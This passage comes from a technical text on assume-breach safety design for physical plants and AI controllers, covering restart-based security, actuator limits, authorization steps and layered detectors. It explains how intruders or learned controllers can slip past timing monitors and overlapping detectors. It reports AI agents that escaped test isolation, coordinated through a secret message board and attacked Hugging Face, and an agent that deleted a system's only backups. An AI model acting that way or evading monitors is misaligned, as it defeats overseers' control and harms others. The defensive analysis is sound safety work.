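Every protection described so far relies on something the adversary can't compromise, such as the decision module, an accurate gauge or the fallback. In *assume-breach design*, the designer instead supposes that an adversary already controls at least one component and asks which harms are still impossible.

### From office networks to physical plants

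The idea comes from computer security. Organizations used to guard the border of their network and largely trust whatever was inside it, so an attacker who got past the border could move freely between machines. In guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative in which the defender treats the network as already compromised, decides on each access request separately, and grants only the privileges the task needs.

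The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection. Rose and colleagues compare older designs to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted throughout the terminal. They recommend making trusted zones as small as possible by moving the checks close to the resources being protected. Their examples of these resources include actuators, the motors and valves through which a computer acts on the world.

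Zero trust mainly regulates who may do what. A physical plant also needs limits on what an authorized action can cause. The water tank's learned controller is authorized to open the inlet, so it would pass any credential check even while overfilling the tank. The table applies the assume-breach question to the tank.

| Component under the adversary's control | What the adversary can do | What can still prevent an overflow |
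|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Request the most dangerous command at every step | A decision module on separate hardware |
| Monitor and decision module | Suppress every alarm and every switch | A separate timer that restarts the system, or an inlet too narrow to fill the tank quickly |
| World model | Make dangerous states look safe to every check that uses the model | An overflow pipe, which needs no model while the system runs |

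### A decision module on its own chip

If all parts of a Simplex system run on one computer, an intruder who takes over the operating system also controls the decision module and the fallback. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) puts both on a separate chip, as an earlier variant of Simplex had done. The chip reads the sensors, passes the readings to the main computer and sends the final commands to the motor. An intruder on the main computer can propose any command, but can't falsify the readings that the decision module uses or override its decision.

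Mohan and colleagues also added a monitor that times the controller's program. Control programs tend to be simple and repeat the same calculation, so their running times vary little. In the test system, which balances a rod on a moving cart, one calculation took between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds. The monitor accepted times from 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds because messages to the chip arrive with slightly different delays. It also checked the computer's idle time to catch an intruder who left the control program unchanged and ran other code between calculations.

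Because the monitor responds only to time, Mohan and colleagues tested it by adding a loop of extra arithmetic to the controller. Even the shortest loop took the running time outside its normal range, a change the monitor could detect within 5.7 microseconds. They also simulated an intruder who applied the maximum voltage to topple the rod as fast as possible. A decision module that measured only the rod and cart took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to detect this attack, about 17,500 times as long.

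These figures show how quickly the monitor detects extra code, but an adaptive intruder might add very little. A calculation that normally takes 4.8 microseconds can take 0.9 microseconds longer, or about 2,400 processor cycles, without leaving the accepted range. Overwriting a single number in the controller's memory adds no instructions, so it would hardly change the timing. An optimizer inside a learned controller would also escape this monitor, because the controller would be running exactly the program its developers installed.

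In all these cases, the decision module still checks the physical state, so the rod should stay up. But it protects only against dangers its designers have listed, as Mohan and colleagues acknowledge. The Stuxnet worm, for example, ran a motor at 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,604, although the motor's normal range was 807 to 1,210. A decision module without a rule about motor frequency would have let these commands through.

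### Restarting before an intruder can do damage

A system can also remove intruders without detecting them. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017), Abdi, Chen and colleagues reload trusted software regularly, whether or not anyone suspects an attack. Their design in *Guaranteed Physical Security with Restart-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) relies on physical inertia, since water takes time to rise and a room takes time to heat up even if an adversary controls every command.

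After each restart, the computer loads its software from memory that nobody can alter during operation. It keeps its network and debugging connections closed while the fallback controls the plant. Meanwhile, another program reads the sensors and calculates how long the plant could withstand an adversary in full control. It sends the result to a separate timer chip, which accepts only one such message per cycle. The computer then opens its connections and starts the main controller. When that time runs out, the timer chip forces a restart, whatever the software is doing.

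Let x be the current state, δ the time until the next restart, and T the time that the restart takes. S is the safe set and R the recoverable set. Let Y be the set of all states in which the plant could be at time δ + T if an adversary had chosen every command until then. The restart time δ is acceptable if, for some further period T′,

1. no sequence of commands can take the plant from x out of S before time δ + T,
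2. from every state in Y, the fallback keeps the plant in S for the period T′, and
3. at the end of T′, the plant is in R.

These conditions cover all future times because the first covers the attack and the restart, the second covers the recovery, and the fallback can keep the plant safe permanently from R. If no δ meets the conditions, the fallback stays in control until the plant has a larger margin.

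Suppose the tank stands at 60 cm and a restart takes two steps. The adversary can add 4 cm per step, the model allows 1 cm of inflow, and the inlet keeps following the last command during the restart. The condition is then 60 + 5 × (δ + 2) ≤ 100, so the next restart must begin within six steps. From 80 cm, it must begin within two. At 90 cm, it would have to begin immediately, so the fallback first drains the tank. With an inflow of 1 cm, the level falls by 2 cm per step and reaches 80 cm after five steps.

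This guarantee doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, so a stealthy intruder gains nothing by staying below an alarm threshold. It also holds if the main controller has a backdoor that survives every restart, provided that the fallback and the program that sets the timer are sound. But the calculation still uses the world model. If a diverted stream has raised the inflow to 3 cm, the level can rise by 7 cm per step and the tank can overflow on the sixth step, just as the restart begins. Allowing for 3 cm of inflow in the calculation would prevent this, but would require a restart within three steps instead of six.

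Abdi and colleagues tested the design on a small laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30°C.

| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time until the next restart | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds |
| Time needed to restart | 0.39 seconds | 10 seconds (assumed) |
| Share of time with the main controller running | 64.3% | 99.9% |

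In the hardest helicopter test, the attacker switched off the fans as soon as the main controller took over. The helicopter never hit the surface below it, but the fallback spent most of each cycle recovering, so the helicopter made no progress on its mission. In the warehouse, the attacker turned on both heaters while it was 45°C outside, and the system restarted before the room passed 30°C. The method therefore suits slow plants best, because in fast ones an attacker can still stop useful work even though it can't cause a crash.

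Restarting less often than the conditions require may still help, but it can also make damage more likely. If an intruder has a 1% chance of causing damage within each cycle, the chance over 100 cycles is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Abdi and colleagues give an example in which regular restarts increase the chance of damage over part of the period they consider. Without restarts, an attack on that system tends to succeed either early or much later, and each restart gives the attacker another chance at an early success. A restart removes the intruder's code but leaves the weakness the intruder used, so Abdi and colleagues suggest changing details such as the program's layout in memory at each restart.

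The guarantee also requires accurate sensors, working actuators and a stored copy of the software that the attacker can't change. In *Enabling Secure Boot for Real-Time Restart-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) object that existing designs don't prevent an attacker from modifying the operating system or the application so that the attack survives a restart, and they propose a secure boot mechanism in response.

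*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) explains that some systems restart only after a crash. This avoids needless interruptions, but an intruder who keeps the controller running may never trigger a restart. If the system restarts on a timer instead, an intruder can stay only until the next restart.

### Limits built into the actuators

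The restart calculation assumes that an adversary can add at most 4 cm of water per step. If only software enforces this limit, an adversary who controls the software can remove it. The table shows how the inlet's *physical* capacity affects the tank at 60 cm, again with 1 cm of inflow and a restart that takes two steps.

| Most water the inlet can add per step | Fastest possible rise per step | Longest safe time until the next restart |
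|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | 13 cm | 1 step |
| 4 cm | 5 cm | 6 steps |
| 1 cm | 2 cm | 18 steps |

A narrow inlet protects the tank even if the adversary has taken over the controller, the decision module and the monitor, but it also makes the tank fill slowly when there is no attack. *DARIA* (Giraldo, Kafash and colleagues, 2020) addresses the general problem of how to design actuators that resist arbitrary attacks.

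The best actuator limits restrict dangerous actions without restricting the recovery. This is easy in the tank because the inlet and the drain are separate, so designers can limit the inlet without narrowing the drain, which the fallback relies on. It is harder in a helicopter because the same motors can cause a crash or prevent one, and weaker motors might not be able to stop a fall.

Software agents can have comparable limits. In the previous section's example from He and Yu, an agent deleted a system's only usable backups. If the storage device had blocked all deletions for 30 days, no agent could have caused that loss, even by misleading every validator on the panel. The device would need a clock and settings that the agents couldn't change, and old backups would take up space for longer.

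### Authorizing each physical action

Fixed limits can't exclude every harmful action, because the same action may be safe in one state and dangerous in another. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of the company STATE16, therefore proposes an independent authorization step between an AI model and the machine it controls. This step may authorize each proposed action, modify it, block it, trigger a fallback or refer the decision to a person.

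Like the set-valued monitor, the check covers every state that the machine might be in. Let U be the set of these states, and write each safety rule k as a function c_k that is at most zero when action a obeys the rule in state s. The conservative version authorizes a only if

max c_k(a, s) ≤ 0, where the maximum is over all states s in U and all rules k.

Or's example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. It takes 0.25 seconds to react, can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, and should keep a margin of 0.2 metres. It therefore needs

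1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

to stop safely. If an obstacle blocks the robot's view and only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the authorization step should refuse, even if the model is confident that the path is free. It could instead reduce the speed to 1 metre per second, which requires only 0.76 metres.

In another version of the example, the robot's outdated map wrongly shows an aisle as free. The instruction is harmless, and the low-level controller may accept the command because it uses the same map. An authorization step that relied on that map would make the same mistake. Under assume-breach design, the authorization step needs its own evidence, such as a separate distance sensor, and U has to include every state that an attacker could be hiding. The number of trusted channels determines how small U can be. If U is too large, the check blocks almost everything.

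The authorization step must also be the only route to the motors. If the main computer can send commands to them directly, an intruder there can ignore a refusal. The review organizes existing research and doesn't test a complete system, so it specifies such a step but gives no evidence of how well one would withstand an attack.

### Three layers against chance and against an opponent

Designers often combine several layers of protection, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of random faults. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a given fault with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

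Adding layers also adds false alarms. If each of three layers raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless runs, again independently, at least one does so on 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of those runs. Requiring two of the three to agree lowers this to 0.7%, but the system then misses 2.8% of random faults instead of 0.1%, and an adversary needs to evade only two layers instead of all three.

An adaptive adversary chooses the fault, so the 0.1% miss rate doesn't apply. The adversary needs only one harmful action that all three layers miss. If a million different attacks are possible and the layers' misses are independent, about 1,000 attacks get past all three. It would take seven such layers to bring the expected number below one.

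Layers still make it harder to find an attack that evades detection. An adversary who knows nothing about them and tries one random attack on the live plant has a 99.9% chance of setting off an alarm, and the operators may then stop him. But if he can build a copy of the system, he can test attacks there until one sets off no alarm, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. Drone experiments by Dash and colleagues suggest that building such a copy is realistic, since their procedure reconstructed a detector from a handful of observed missions.

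The water tank shows how large the overlap can be. Suppose it has a cumulative-sum detector, a watermark test and an OOD detector that flags readings above 90 cm. All three miss the adversary from the earlier example, who hides 1.5 cm of water per step. The OOD detector misses him because the gauge still reads about 80 cm. The tank overflows after 14 steps. All three detectors read the same gauge, so adding more layers that rely on it would not help much.

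An overflow pipe at 95 cm changes the result because it works without the gauge. If it can carry 5 cm per step, it can drain the controller's 4 cm plus an inflow of 1 cm. The detectors' blind spots still overlap, but attacks in the overlap no longer cause an overflow unless the adversary also blocks the pipe or brings in more water than the pipe can carry. The system can therefore be safe even when the blind spots overlap, as long as the adversary can't carry out any harmful action within the overlap.

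### What makes layers different

Layers can share a weakness through a service they all depend on. During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI assumed that certain AI agents couldn't reach the internet or communicate with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they did both by exploiting a shared internal service for software packages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research focused on how the agents used a secret message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A monitoring alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to discover the activity, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on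 earlier signs. The tests didn't involve a verified world model, so the incident is evidence only about isolation and monitoring.

Separate sensors help most when they work on different physical principles and send their data by different routes. A pressure gauge at the bottom of a water tank measures the weight of the water, while an ultrasonic gauge above it times an echo off the surface. Foam might mislead the ultrasonic gauge but would have little effect on the pressure gauge. But if both gauges send their readings through the same network, an intruder on that network can falsify both.

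Layers that use the same world model share its errors, as the tank's fallback did with the undiscovered return pipe. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a guard for self-driving cars that simulates each proposed action and checks whether the result is safe. Engineers can verify the guard's program thoroughly, but it will still approve an action that hits a pedestrian if the car's perception system has left that pedestrian out of the model.

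Separate teams can make the same mistakes even without sharing a model, because some situations are difficult for everyone. Suppose one situation in ten is hard. Each team's layer misses 82% of faults in hard situations and 2% in easy ones, or 10% overall. Even if the teams' misses are independent within each kind of situation, all three miss a fault with probability

0.1 × 0.82³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ ≈ 5.5%,

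which is 55 times the 0.1% in the simple calculation. An adversary who creates only hard situations gets past all three layers 55% of the time, without knowing anything else about them.

Bloomfield and Rushby say there is little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than those without. It is hard to show that diversity helps in a particular case, and to measure by how much. Attackers can make the benefit even harder to estimate, since they have a reason to look for failures that the components share.

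Engineers can also make components differ so that an attack causes a detectable failure. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) describes BFT++, which uses several redundant controllers. Software diversity or randomized memory makes the active controllers crash when someone tries to exploit them. A backup controller receives the same inputs after a delay, so the system can discard the malicious input before the backup processes it, then restore the other controllers from the backup. This works against attacks that depend on details of the software, but it wouldn't stop a false sensor reading that every version of the program accepts as valid.

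### Ending in a guard that engineers can analyse

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue for a hierarchy of runtime checks. They don't believe engineers can understand a learned component well enough to show that it will almost never fail, and they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They would therefore guard each AI component with a simpler or different system, guard that system in turn, and end with conventional guards that engineers can analyse fully. Such a hierarchy could provide strong assurance even if the AI components at the top are unreliable.

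One example of a final guard is automatic emergency braking, which can use radar and a simple model of how the car moves. Engineers can verify it for a narrow range of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it may brake hard unnecessarily, which could cause a rear-end collision, and it doesn't protect against other dangers.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a layer between the main system and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system classifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake would stop the car abruptly at the last moment. The middle layer, which uses machine learning to build a different model, could earlier treat the object as a possible hazard and make the car change lanes. Nobody has to prove that this layer is safe, because its purpose is to make emergency braking less frequent.

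The arrangement suits an adversarial setting better than three similar detectors would, mainly because engineers can work out where a simple guard fails. They can state the speeds and distances at which the brake is too late and look for another protection for those cases. Nobody can currently list the inputs that two learned detectors would both miss.

But the simple guard can easily lose its independence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest covering more situations with several emergency systems and a selector that switches off those that don't apply. The selector will probably need machine learning to recognize the situation. An adversary who makes a highway look like a city street to the selector could then switch off the highway brake without deceiving the brake's radar. Leaving all the emergency systems on would prevent this, but the car would brake unnecessarily more often.
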